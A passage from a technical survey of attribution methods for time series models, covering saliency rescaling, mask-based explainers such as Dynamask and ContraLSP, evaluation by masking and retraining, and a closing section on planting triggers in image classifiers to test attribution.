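On Rare Time, where few time steps matter, TSR raised the gradient's AUPR from 0.027 to 0.307 for the transformer and from 0.218 to 0.378 for the LSTM with attention, but lowered it from 0.334 to 0.103 for the TCN. TSR is therefore worth trying when relevant steps are rare, but its benefit depends on the network, so users should confirm it on data with a planted signal, using the same architecture.

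### Signals without a moment

All these methods assume that some cells matter and others don't. But a signal can also be sparse in a way that no set of cells captures. Suppose one class of series contains a wave with five cycles over 50 steps and another class contains a wave with seven. A series of 50 steps can be broken down into 26 frequencies, from 0 to 25 cycles. If the model's score is the strength of the five-cycle wave, it depends on only one of those frequencies, or about 4% of them, even though the wave spans all 50 time steps.

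With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each step of a pure wave a score proportional to the square of its value. For a wave with five cycles, the map has ten bright bands, one at each peak and trough, and gives almost nothing to the steps where the wave crosses zero, even though the crossings are as much a part of the frequency as the peaks. The map scores the time steps correctly, but a reader could learn that frequency mattered only by counting the bands and guessing what they meant.

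Trends cause a similar problem. If the label depends on whether a series rises or falls, a model can multiply each value by its signed distance from the middle of the series and add up the results. Its gradient is zero in the middle and largest in magnitude at the two ends. A reader might conclude that something happened at the beginning and the end, even though the model used the slope of the whole series.

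*Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* tested such cases on simulated data. The researchers applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and a version of SHAP to LSTMs and convolutional networks and found that they failed systematically when the class depended on a dominant frequency or a trend. The researchers suggest that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT could be redesigned to score these hidden properties directly.

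The later paper *Time series saliency maps* does this for Integrated Gradients. Its method transforms the series first and then assigns scores to the parts, which can be frequencies, statistically independent components, or a trend and a seasonal pattern. In the wave example, all the credit would go to one frequency. The researchers demonstrate the method on heart rates from wearable sensors, on the detection of epileptic seizures and on a large pretrained forecasting model. These tasks have no planted answers, so the results show that the maps can be informative, but not how precise they are. The user also has to choose the transformation, and a wrong choice can turn a sparse signal into a dense one, as when a frequency transformation spreads a single spike in time over all frequencies.

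### Newer networks

The benchmark's networks date from 2020 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of it on current architectures. *WinTSR* (2024) comes closest. It adapts TSR to windows of time and tests it on five newer models, including DLinear, iTransformer and a pretrained model called CALF. The paper reports that its method consistently outperforms others across these models. But it uses three real datasets in which the important features aren't known in advance, so it doesn't show whether the maps still highlight the wrong features at the right moment.

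Results from 2020 may not carry over to these models because of how they process their inputs. DLinear is linear, so the original TSR with the gradient would return a blank map. iTransformer swaps the time and feature axes, taking the whole history of one feature as a unit and multiplying it by a matrix that all the features share. By the same reasoning as for the LSTM, its gradient maps should tend to make the opposite mistake and highlight the right feature at too many moments. The Rare Time and Rare Feature datasets could test this prediction. If it is right, iTransformer should do worse, relative to the base rate, on Rare Time than on Rare Feature.

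## Methods designed to select few inputs

Temporal Saliency Rescaling corrects a saliency map after a standard method has produced it. Mask-based explainers instead assume that few inputs matter when they create the map. They hide as much of the input as they can while keeping the model's output the same, and count whatever they can't hide as relevant.

### The objective

A mask-based explainer gives every input cell a mask value m between 0 and 1. A cell with m = 1 keeps its real value, and a cell with m = 0 receives an uninformative replacement, such as zero. The explainer leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the mask values, usually by gradient descent, to make this sum as small as possible:

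error + λₐ · size + λ_c · jumps

The error is the difference between the model's output on the altered input and its original output. The size term grows with the number of cells the mask keeps. The jumps term grows when a feature's mask values change from one step to the next, so it favours smooth masks. The user chooses the weights λₐ and λ_c.

The function 3a + b + 0.1c, which gives the decoy c a small weight, illustrates the effect of the size term. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 5, the output is 7.5, and c contributes 0.5 of it. Suppose the mask holds only zeros and ones, hidden inputs become zero, the error is the squared change in output, and the size term adds a penalty of λ for each kept input. Hiding c causes an error of 0.25, so for any λ between 0.25 and 12, the mask with the lowest total of error and penalty keeps a and b and hides c. Above 12, it also hides a.

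Unlike the standard methods, a mask can remove the small scores that add up over thousands of decoys. But it no longer shows that the model uses c, and the number of inputs it keeps depends on a penalty that the user sets.

### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted the idea from image classification to time series in their method Dynamask. Their main change concerns the replacement. A rise in blood pressure is a rise only in relation to the values around it, so they replace a hidden cell with an average of the same feature at neighbouring steps, which flattens the rise. They offer three versions:

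- A Gaussian blur takes a weighted average over time, in which nearby steps count most. The average gets wider as m falls from 1 to 0.
- A fade to the moving average computes m · x + (1 − m) · (the mean of the surrounding 2W + 1 steps), where W is the number of steps on each side.
- A third version averages only past steps, for forecasting tasks in which the future is unknown.

For the size term, the user chooses a target share a of the cells. Dynamask sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with an ideal list, in which the last share a are ones and the rest are zeros. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. With ten cells and a = 20%, a mask with two ones and eight zeros has a penalty of 0, while a mask with 0.2 everywhere has a penalty of 1.6. A plain penalty on the sum of the mask values would be the same for both masks, since both add up to 2. Dynamask's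 penalty therefore pushes the values towards 0 or 1 and also limits how many are high.

The jumps term adds up the absolute differences between each mask value and the next one in time:

jumps = Σ |mₜ₊₁,ᵢ − mₜ,ᵢ|

If the user doesn't know what share a of the inputs to select, Dynamask can fit masks for several values of a and choose the mask with the smallest a whose error stays below a tolerance ε. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this an extremal mask.

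The white-box tests could not show whether Dynamask ranks inputs better than simpler methods, so its state task matters more. This task uses a trained GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 200 hidden units, and one feature in three is relevant at each step. Dynamask marked far fewer inputs than Integrated Gradients and ranked them slightly better. None of the other seven methods had an AUPRC above 0.70, compared with 0.85 for Dynamask.

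Liu and colleagues later ran a version of the same task in which the probabilities of switching between states change over time, and got almost the opposite result. Both studies report AUP and AUR over score thresholds.

| Method | AUP, original | AUR, original | AUP, rerun | AUR, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
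| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If one feature in three was again relevant at each step, Dynamask's AUP of 0.36 was hardly better than chance. The change in the data seems too small to explain the reversal. Dynamask's settings, such as the target share, may differ. The treatment of negative scores may also differ, which can raise the share of inputs that Integrated Gradients appears to mark without changing how it ranks them. The original result is therefore weak evidence that Dynamask outperforms Integrated Gradients on trained networks.

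### Learning what to put in place of hidden inputs

Enguehard (2023) argued in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* that there is little reason to fix the replacement in advance. His method, ExtrMask, trains a small network φ to produce the replacements at the same time as it fits the mask:

altered input = m · x + (1 − m) · φ(x)

ExtrMask also penalises the size of φ(x), which pulls the replacements towards zero unless another value helps to preserve the output. Without this penalty, φ could copy x. The error would then be zero even with an empty mask, and the map would be blank.

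Liu and colleagues object that such replacements can fail in two ways. They may look unlike any real series, or they may stay so close to the original that they still reveal its class. Their own method, ContraLSP, tries to replace hidden cells with values typical of other kinds of series. It works as follows:

1. A network produces a replacement series for every example.
2. ContraLSP splits these replacements into two clusters by similarity.
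3. For each replacement, it picks the nearest members of the same cluster and random members of the other.
4. It trains the network to move the replacement closer to the other cluster than to its own.

This procedure uses no class labels, so the other cluster may not match the other class, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting counterfactuals may be too weak. The printed training loss also subtracts the margin, so the loss is zero even for a replacement that stays somewhat closer to its own cluster. This contradicts the stated aim, and anyone who reimplements the method would need to check the margin's sign.

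ContraLSP also changes the mask. Each cell has a gate with a trainable value μ′, to which the method adds random noise during training before cutting the result off at 0 and 1. The size penalty is the expected number of open gates:

size = Σ Φ(μ′ / δ)

Here δ is the standard deviation of the noise. Once a gate is clearly open, opening it further barely increases the penalty, so the penalty doesn't hold important cells at intermediate values. The method makes the gate values follow the series' trend over time by passing them through a learned function of the series, instead of penalising jumps.

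Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the white-box sum of squares. They also built a harder version with two groups of 50 series. In one group, the function adds the squares of the relevant cells, and in the other it squares their sum, so each cell's effect depends on the others. The table gives the rare-time results, with entropy in hundreds.

| Method | AUR, one group | Entropy | AUR, two groups | Entropy |
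|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 47.6 | 0.15 | 54.6 |
| Dynamask | 0.67 | 37.2 | 0.51 | 47.3 |
| ExtrMask | 0.88 | 13.1 | 0.83 | 27.4 |
| ContraLSP | 0.97 | 4.7 | 0.94 | 4.4 |

AUP was 0.99 or 1.00 throughout. In the rare-feature tests, which the paper calls rare-observation tests, Integrated Gradients again had an AUR of 0.13, and ContraLSP again came first on every metric except AUP.

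Since AUR is the mean rescaled score of the relevant cells, a correct map of contributions should get a low AUR, as Integrated Gradients does. Comparing the three mask-based methods is more informative, because all of them are designed to produce masks of zeros and ones. ContraLSP's mask comes close to the true one.

A strongly sparse method should not achieve this, however. Hiding a relevant cell with value x changes the sum of squares by x², so the squared error is x⁴. To keep 97% of normally distributed cells, a method that judged each cell separately could use a penalty of only about 0.000002 per kept cell. Such a small penalty works in a white-box test because the decoys have exactly zero influence, so any positive penalty removes them. In a trained network, hiding a decoy that contributed 0.01 to the output would cause a squared error of 0.0001, which exceeds the penalty, so the method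 would keep the decoy. ContraLSP's smoothing may also preserve weak cells next to strong ones, but either way the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on networks that put small weights on decoys.

ContraLSP also scored well on trained networks. In the rerun of the state task, its AUP was 0.90 and its AUR 0.81, compared with 0.87 and 0.77 for ExtrMask. Liu and colleagues then removed its components one at a time. In the state task, AUP fell from 0.90 to 0.88 without the contrastive training of the replacements, which is within the variation between runs, and to 0.77 without the trend function. In a second task, AUP was 0.98 for the full method, 0.97 without contrastive training and 0.92 without the trend function. In these tests, the counterfactual replacements, which Liu and colleagues present as their main idea, mattered much less than the trend function's smoothing.

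Other researchers repeated Enguehard's experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"*, which reports some discrepancies but generally supports his main conclusions. ExtrMask is therefore the better-checked choice for now, although ContraLSP has higher scores.

### Explainers from 2025 and 2026

Most tests of newer explainers plant recognisable patterns in the data instead of adding a constant to a block of cells. *TimeSAE* (2026) describes several such datasets, most of which come from a 2023 paper by Queen and colleagues. In FreqShapes, spikes point up or down and recur every 10 or every 17 steps, which gives four classes. In SeqComb, each series contains two stretches of 10 to 20 steps that rise or fall, and their arrangement determines the class. In LowVar, the signal is a stretch of low variance in a noisy series.

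*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.22 for Dynamask and 0.75 for Integrated Gradients on FreqShapes. A method designed for sparsity can therefore perform much worse than a standard one on a trained network. Both of Dynamask's assumptions about time may hurt it here because the spikes are short and isolated, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

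Zheng and colleagues' own method, TimeX++, trains one network to produce masks for all series. A second network turns each masked series into a complete one that resembles the training data, and the classifier sees only this completed series. In place of a target share, the user sets a prior probability r that a cell belongs to the mask. If π is the probability that the mask network assigns to a cell, the cell's penalty is:

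π ln(π / r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π) / (1 − r))

The researchers call this a sparse prior, but their default for attribution is r = 0.5, which doesn't favour small masks. At that value, the penalty is 0.69 whether a cell is kept or hidden with certainty, and zero at π = 0.5. With r = 0.05, the penalty would be 3.0 for keeping a cell and 0.05 for hiding it. When the relevant set is expected to be small, it makes sense to lower r and check how much the map changes.

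*ShapeX* (2025) scores whole segments instead of single cells. It cuts a series into segments that resemble learned characteristic shapes and computes a Shapley value for each one. On its synthetic datasets, its AUPRC was on average 58% higher, in relative terms, than the second-best method's, and its AUR was 21% higher, but its AUP was slightly lower. We would expect this pattern if the method finds whole planted segments but includes some cells around them.

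*CoLaX* (2026) compares its explainer, one of the newest, with Dynamask, TimeX++ and *ShapeX*, among others, and measures AUP, AUR and AUPRC on data with known ground truth. That ground truth marks only time steps, so the test cannot detect attribution maps that find the right time step but the wrong feature. It would be useful to run these explainers on the older rare-time and rare-feature grids as well.

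### How many inputs should a mask keep?

The most practical objection to mask-based explainers is that the user may have to supply the number of relevant inputs, which is often what she wants to find out. Dynamask's search for the smallest sufficient share does not reliably solve this, because the smallest sufficient set is usually smaller than the relevant set, as the opening case shows.

Suppose a network's score is the sum of the 100 planted cells, and masking a cell sets it to zero. The mask that needs the fewest cells keeps the largest values first, and we can use the normal distribution to calculate how many it needs for a typical positive series.

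| Share of the score to preserve | Cells needed | Share of the grid | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 90% | 50 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 100% | 62 | 2.5% | 62% |

Even an exact match needs only 62 cells, because the positive and negative values in the other 38 cancel out. The search would therefore select 2.5% of the grid, when 4% matters.

The gap is much wider for classifiers because Dynamask compares predicted probabilities. In this example, a classifier with accurate probabilities would still give its predicted class a probability above 99.99% with only the two largest cells as input. The smallest sufficient mask would have a recall of 2%. Comparing the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities avoids this problem, and is the better choice for a user who wants to find most of the relevant inputs.

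Crabbé and van der Schaar also suggest raising the area setting, a, gradually and watching features appear in order of importance. This turns the masks back into a ranking but requires fitting many of them. A single mask of zeros and ones ranks poorly. When Mercier and colleagues restored points in order of their scores, Dynamask needed 55% of the data to reach 90% agreement on a set of handwriting movements, while none of the other eleven methods needed more than 34%. The researchers attribute such results to Dynamask's yes-or-no scores, and they also list the area setting and the continuity term as drawbacks. They did not tune any of the methods, which probably hurt Dynamask more than those with nothing to tune.

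Later methods still require a choice of sparsity, but through different parameters. ExtrMask and ContraLSP use a weight on the size of the mask, and TimeX++ uses a parameter r. Liu and colleagues describe having to choose sparsity settings for each dataset as an inherent limitation of their method.

### Do the penalties match the planted answer?

A penalty on size is an assumption that few inputs matter, and a penalty on jumps is an assumption that they form unbroken stretches of time. Test designers often plant exactly such answers. We can count the jumps in three correct masks with 125 relevant cells each, assuming that none of the stretches touch the ends of the series:

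| Position of the 125 relevant cells | Jumps in the correct mask |
|---|---|
| 5 features × 25 consecutive steps | 10 |
| 25 features × 5 consecutive steps | 50 |
| 125 isolated cells | 250 |

For the same λ_c, the penalty on the correct answer is 25 times as large when the cells are isolated as when they form long stretches. A mask-based explainer can therefore do better on the usual layouts for reasons unrelated to the model it explains. ContraLSP's smoothing, which added 0.13 to its AUP in the state task, may be an example.

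Zheng and colleagues defend the continuity penalty by arguing that meaningful features in time series typically occur as contiguous segments rather than isolated spikes. This assumption is reasonable for a heartbeat or a spoken word but poor for anomaly detection, where a single point can change the prediction.

A method can legitimately use an assumption that is true of the data, but a benchmark should show how much of the method's score comes from that assumption. One test is to scatter the same number of planted cells at random and check whether the method still outperforms the others. Another is to build the same assumption into the standard methods, for example by averaging a gradient map over a few neighbouring time steps before scoring it. If the smoothed gradient map then scores as well as the mask-based method, the mask-based method's advantage came from the smoothness assumption.

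### What do the hidden inputs turn into?

When few inputs are relevant, a successful mask hides almost everything, so the model receives a series unlike any in its training data. In the opening case, the root sum of squares of a typical series is about 51, but it falls to about 14 after a correct mask sets the 2,400 irrelevant cells to zero. The model may respond unpredictably to such an input, and the mask will then reflect those responses as well as the model's normal behaviour.

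In LowVar, the values that replace masked inputs can be misleading. The classifier detects a low-variance stretch, and a moving average over 11 steps of independent noise has only an eleventh of the original variance, so masking the background this way makes it look like the signal.

The opposite danger is that the replacement preserves the signal it is meant to remove. In the rare-feature version of the opening case, two features carry a constant signal for all 50 steps. A moving average removes most of the noise but leaves the constant, so the network's score hardly changes even when the mask hides every cell. Dynamask would then have no basis for ranking the two relevant features above the others. In the rare-time version, the signal lasts for only two steps and an 11-step average leaves 18% of it, so the same replacement works much better. Dynamask passed the white-box rare-feature test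 because the relevant values there fluctuated around zero, so averaging them made their squares small.

The mask itself can also reveal the predicted class. A mask network that has seen the whole series could keep one meaningless cell at step 1 for class A and another at step 2 for class B. If a second network completes the series, as in TimeX++, it could learn which class each position indicates and fill in a pattern typical of that class. The classifier's output would then match its original prediction, even though the kept cells had played no part in that prediction. TimeX++ penalises completed series that don't look like real ones, but a realistic pattern of the right class would avoid this penalty.

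With synthetic data, the designer can avoid most of these problems by filling hidden cells with fresh draws from the known background and averaging the error over several draws. She can test any other replacement by hiding every cell in many series and running the model on the results. If the model can still tell the classes apart, the replacement contains information about the label, and the mask can't be trusted. If a separate network generates the masks, she should also take the original series, redraw the cells that a mask keeps, and check whether the model's output changes.

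### One sufficient set among many

When inputs are redundant, a mask-based explainer returns one sufficient set and gives no sign that others exist, and no choice of replacement can solve this. In the opening case, any nine of the 100 planted cells would normally be enough to classify a series, and there are about 1.9 trillion such sets. A doctor who reads the mask may conclude that a measurement outside it played no role, even though that measurement would have worked just as well as one inside.

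The defence of the explainer is that it correctly identifies a set of inputs that suffices for the output, which is a narrower task than finding every relevant input. A short sufficient set can be more useful than a list of everything the model used, but it may leave out other relevant inputs. Fitting the mask several times from different starting values would show how stable it is, and cells that appear in only some of the masks are probably interchangeable.

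An explainer usually chooses a mask that preserves the output, which is called the preservation game. It can also reverse the objective and search for the smallest set of cells whose removal changes the output, which is called the deletion game. If a model takes the maximum of ten identical inputs, the preservation game keeps only one of them, while the deletion game must remove all ten and therefore finds the whole relevant set.

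The deletion game has worked badly so far. *On the Reproducibility of*, a second attempt to repeat Enguehard's work, describes his results as state of the art with the preservation game but poor with the deletion game, and it proposes a revised loss function for the latter. The objective may cause this weakness, because when a model is sensitive to small changes, deleting a few cells can alter its output even if those cells didn't support the original prediction.

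### Building the selection into the model

All the explainers above are designed to find a few inputs in a model that may use many. A developer who can still train the model can instead make it use only a few. LassoNet gives each input a direct connection to the output and lets the hidden layers use an input only if the weight of that connection is not zero. An L1 penalty on these weights then removes some inputs entirely. Stochastic gates multiply each input by a trainable gate during training, much as ContraLSP does for each example after the model is trained.

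The choice between the two approaches depends on what went wrong. If a network has memorised noise in the decoys, a correct explanation has to include decoys, and only a different network can give a cleaner map. That is why LassoNet found the XOR features in much larger datasets than any attribution method applied to an ordinary network did. But selecting inputs during training can't explain a model that a hospital already uses. It also usually picks one set of inputs for all examples, and if the signal moves from series to series, that set can't exclude any cell because every cell matters in some series.

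*Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) compares two versions of a layer that multiplies each input by a weight before it enters the network. The original layer trains together with the network, while the new one is added to a network that is already trained and stays frozen. The weights start at 1, an L1 penalty shrinks them during training, and each final weight is the importance of that feature across the whole dataset.

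They tested both on an XOR dataset with two relevant features among 50, and on SynthA, which has 30 relevant features among 100. On XOR, the ordinary network was 99.9% accurate, and every method found both features in every run. This supports the earlier conclusion that attribution fails on XOR mainly when the network hasn't learned it. The table shows the results for SynthA. Stability is the average overlap between the top 30 features in different runs.

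| Method | Relevant features in the top 30 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Layer trained with the network | 100% | 1.00 |
| Five standard methods on the ordinary network | 96–99% | 0.86–0.98 |
| Layer added to the frozen network | 90.6% | 0.76 |

The added layer did worse than Integrated Gradients, feature ablation and the other standard methods, even though it was the only one with a penalty designed to select few inputs. In SynthA, 30% of the features are relevant, so it is not a sparse test, and the layer might do better with fewer relevant features. Suwa and colleagues suspect that the structure of the dataset hindered the layer.

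On SynthA, the added layer also improved the network's predictions by suppressing noisy inputs. Its weights therefore describe which inputs would help the network, and these may differ from the inputs that the unmodified network uses.

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, build a time series classifier whose structure makes attribution easier. The model processes a series in three steps:

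1. A convolutional layer turns each short, overlapping segment k into a list of learned numbers, Q.
2. Separately, the model sorts the values of every feature into bins and records how often each bin occurs in the segment, Z.
3. It multiplies the two and adds up the products over all segments, Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ Zₖᵢ · Qₖⱼ. A linear layer computes the class scores from P.

TimeSliver is linear after its first two steps, so each segment's contribution to the score is a simple sum. Before reporting these contributions, it separates the positive from the negative and divides each by the largest of the same sign, to prevent large but meaningless values from dominating the map. As a result, the reported contributions no longer add up to the output.

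The table shows AUPRC on four datasets with planted patterns. SeqComb appears in both single-channel and multichannel versions. COLOR is an earlier self-explaining model for protein sequences.

| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb, one channel | SeqComb, several channels | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
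| COLOR | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

LowVar is the sparsest of the four, since random scores reach only 0.08. TimeSliver's lead over the next-best methods is also smallest there. Integrated Gradients did fairly well on LowVar on average, but its standard deviation of 0.34 means it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

These figures compare models together with their explanation methods. TimeSliver explains its own predictions, while Integrated Gradients and TimeX++ explain a convolutional network that may rely on other parts of the series. Pandey and colleagues report that the models were similarly accurate, but similar accuracy doesn't imply similar use of the inputs. For example, when they replaced the bin counts with a projection of the raw values, accuracy stayed the same but AUPRC fell by 17% on average.

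TimeSliver scores only time points, so it can't identify which features matter when only a few do. Its segment length must also suit the signal. On FreqSum, the maps got worse when segments were longer than 10 steps, because the model assigned importance to whole segments of which only a small part was relevant. Segments of a single step made both the maps and the predictions poor.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

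No method in this group works in general when only a few inputs matter, and a mask can't fix a network that has learned to rely on the wrong inputs. The table lists each failure diagnosed so far with its best-supported remedy.

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has fitted noise in the decoys | More training data, or selection during training with LassoNet or gates | LassoNet found both XOR features at far larger sizes than standard networks | Produces a different model |
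| The map gives credit where other examples have their signal | Adversarial training | Gradients on BlockMNIST then highlighted only the digit | Produces a different model |
| An LSTM's map omits early steps | Input-cell attention | Better maps for early, middle and late signals | New network needed, and less accurate when the signal moved |
| The map finds the right step but the wrong feature | Temporal Saliency Rescaling | Higher scores for two of three networks on Rare Time | Lower score for the third |
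| A graded map has no clear cut-off | ExtrMask or ContraLSP | AUR of 0.88 and 0.97 on white-box rare-time data, with an AUP of 1.00 | Decoys in that test have no influence at all |
| Decoys in a trained network get many small scores | A mask-based explainer, checked on planted data first | Mixed: Dynamask won the original state task, then lost the rerun and FreqShapes | Depends on the settings and the replacement |
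| The map misses a short pattern in a noisy series | TimeX++, or TimeSliver for a new model | AUPRC of 0.95 and 0.99 on LowVar | The test scored time steps only |
| The reference input cancels an interaction | Another reference, or feature ablation | Calculation for x₁ · x₂ | No benchmark result |
| The signal is a frequency or a trend | Transforming the series before attribution | Demonstrations on real data | No planted answers, and the user must pick the transformation |
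| A mask omits interchangeable inputs | Several masks from different starts, or Shapley values | Calculation for ten identical inputs | Costly, and the deletion game has performed poorly |

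## Testing a method beyond synthetic data

Real datasets have no ground-truth mask showing which inputs a network used, such as which cells of a patient's record, so evaluators can't calculate precision, recall or AUPRC. They can still measure how the model's output changes when they alter the inputs ranked highest in an attribution map, or plant a known cause in a realistic model and check whether the method finds it.

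### Masking the top-ranked inputs

A typical masking test has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for one example and rank the inputs by score.
2. Replace the highest-ranked input with an uninformative value, such as zero or random noise.
3. Run the model on the altered example and record its probability for the class it originally predicted.
4. Replace the next input as well, and continue down the ranking. This gives a curve of probability against the number of inputs replaced.
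5. Draw a second curve with the inputs in random or reverse order.

If the map ranks the inputs that the model depends on first, the first curve should fall sooner than the second. The degradation score is the average gap between the two when the second curve uses the reverse order:

average over steps of (probability after masking the lowest-ranked inputs − probability after masking the highest-ranked inputs)

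Suppose the probability falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the top-ranked inputs are removed first, but stays at 0.9 for all three steps in the reverse order. The degradation score is then 0.57. A random ranking scores zero on average.

When masking lowers the predicted probability, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training data. In a raw heart-rate record, for example, a run of zeros looks like cardiac arrest, so masking with zeros could itself change the prediction. Comparing against cells masked in random order doesn't fully control for this, because top-ranked cells often lie next to each other, and one long gap looks different from the same number of masked cells scattered across the series.

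Redundancy causes the opposite problem, where the output stays the same when features are removed even though the attribution map is right. If a model takes the maximum of ten identical inputs, its output doesn't change until all ten are removed.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unfamiliar inputs. It removes the top-ranked share of inputs from every training and test example, trains a new network on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Masked inputs are not unfamiliar to the new network because it was trained on them. If its accuracy is lower than the original network's, the removed inputs probably held information that the remaining ones lack.

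However, ROAR tests a retrained network, so it doesn't measure what the original network used. Suppose the original network used only the first of ten identical inputs, and a correct map marks only that one. When ROAR removes it, the retrained network learns to use the second copy. Accuracy stays the same, so the correct map scores no better than a map of decoys.

The result is more extreme in the opening case, where any nine of the 100 planted cells are enough for almost perfect accuracy. If a map's top 100 cells include 90 of the planted ones, removing them leaves ten planted cells, which is enough to keep accuracy high, so an excellent map would look like a failure. Some researchers reverse the test by keeping the top-ranked inputs and removing the rest, but then a map with only nine planted cells in its top 100 would look like a success.

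Pandey and colleagues used the reversed test on three real datasets. They kept a growing share of the time points, set the others to zero, retrained networks of four different designs at each stage and averaged their accuracy. They scored each method by the area under the accuracy curve, up to 20% of time points kept. On sleep recordings, Integrated Gradients scored 14.2, compared with 9.3 for random maps. On animal sounds, it scored 8.3, compared with 9.1 for random maps. So a good result on one real dataset is little evidence that a method will do well on another.

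On the sleep recordings, accuracy also dropped sharply when Pandey and colleagues stopped masking and used the complete series. They attribute this to time points that count against the right class. But the masks could also have helped the new networks. Each map explains one class, so maps for different classes may keep different positions, and a network can learn to predict the class from the positions alone. Training a classifier on the positions, without the values, would show how well they predict the class.

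### How coarse steps hide a small relevant set

Masking tests are especially weak when few inputs matter, because one decisive cell can move the output as much as hundreds of minor ones. Suppose a model's score for a series of 2,500 cells is 20. One decisive cell contributes 10, 500 minor cells contribute 0.02 each, and the rest contribute nothing. Map A ranks the decisive cell first, followed by the minor cells. Map B ranks 249 minor cells first, the decisive cell 250th, and the other minor cells after that.

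| Cells masked | Share of the series | Fall in score, map A | Fall in score, map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 10.00 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 1% | 10.48 | 0.50 |
| 125 | 5% | 12.48 | 2.50 |
| 250 | 10% | 14.98 | 14.98 |
| 500 | 20% | 19.98 | 19.98 |

Masking 10% of the cells at a time gives the same curve for both maps, but a doctor who looked at the top 20 cells would find the decisive one only in map A.

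The same thing can happen with a larger relevant set. Suppose 125 of the 2,500 cells matter and a map ranks 125 decoys above all of them. After the first 10% step, the evaluator has masked every relevant cell, just as she would have with a perfect map, even though the faulty map's AUPRC is 0.31.

In the anomaly data that Mercier and colleagues tested, feature ablation reached 95% agreement with 2% of the data, Integrated Gradients with 3% and Dynamask with 5%. Measuring in steps of 10% would have hidden these differences, because all three methods would have appeared to need 10%. For sparse data, the evaluator should therefore mask one input, then two, five, ten and so on, and report the early part of the curve separately.

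### When masking scores and ground truth disagree

Even with finer steps, a good masking score may not mean that a map has found the right inputs. We can check this on synthetic data, where both kinds of score are available. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated single-channel series of 150 steps, each with a pattern at a random position in Gaussian noise. The pattern was a constant shift in level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend.

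Both classes contained the same kind of pattern. In four datasets, it was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 and lasted 60 steps in both. In the other four, it was equally strong in both classes but lasted 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in class 0. The relevant steps therefore make up 20% to 40% of each series, so these datasets don't test the case where only a few steps matter.

The researchers trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. Test accuracy was at least 90% in every case but one, where InceptionTime reached 72%. The researchers then computed attribution maps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They scored the maps by AUPRC, corrected for the base rate, and by the degradation score after masking as many time steps as the pattern contained, using zeros or fresh noise as the replacement.

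The two scores often ranked the classes in opposite order. The maps were better for class 1 by corrected AUPRC in seven of the eight datasets, but better for class 0 by the degradation score in six. When Baer and colleagues compared the scores series by series, the average rank correlations for each dataset and class ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. These correlations would have been close to 1 if the degradation score were a good substitute for ground truth.

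This is strong evidence that the scores aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the masking score was the wrong one. When only the length of the pattern differs, a network can recognise class 0 by the steps where the pattern is missing, as in the positional layouts. A correct map would then get a low AUPRC for class 0. The longer pattern also gives class 1 a higher base rate, which the correction doesn't fully remove. A difference in length can't explain the datasets in which only strength differed, where class 1 also had the higher AUPRC every time. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on part of a pattern, such as the points where a level shift begins and ends. Redrawing parts of each series would have shown which steps the networks used.

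Differences between classes matter even more when one class is defined by the absence of a signal, as in most anomaly detection. Suppose 95% of records are normal, and a network classifies a record as normal unless it contains a spike. Normal records have no spike to mask, so every attribution map of one has a degradation score near zero. A method that averages 0.8 on the records with spikes would then average only about 0.04 over all records. Evaluators should therefore report the score for each class separately.

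### Planting a trigger in a realistic model

As a middle ground between synthetic data and real data with no known answers, an evaluator can train a large, realistic network to respond to a trigger she chooses, as an attacker would. She can then test a method on natural data while knowing one cause of the network's output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* with ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

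The researchers inserted a small picture, such as a smiley or a clownfish, at a random place in one of every 3,000 training images and changed the label of those images. After two more passes through the training data, the network classified almost any photograph with the smiley in it as a bullfrog. The four inserted pictures triggered the intended label on 92% to 98% of new images, which confirms that the network relied on them. Each covered 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or about 8%.

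Casper and colleagues applied sixteen attribution methods to 100 images with triggers, in ResNet50 and VGG19. They scored each attribution map by its correlation with a mask of the trigger's location. For comparison, they scored an edge detector that ignored the network. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. The gradient, feature ablation, permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling were modestly better on average, and the other methods were not.

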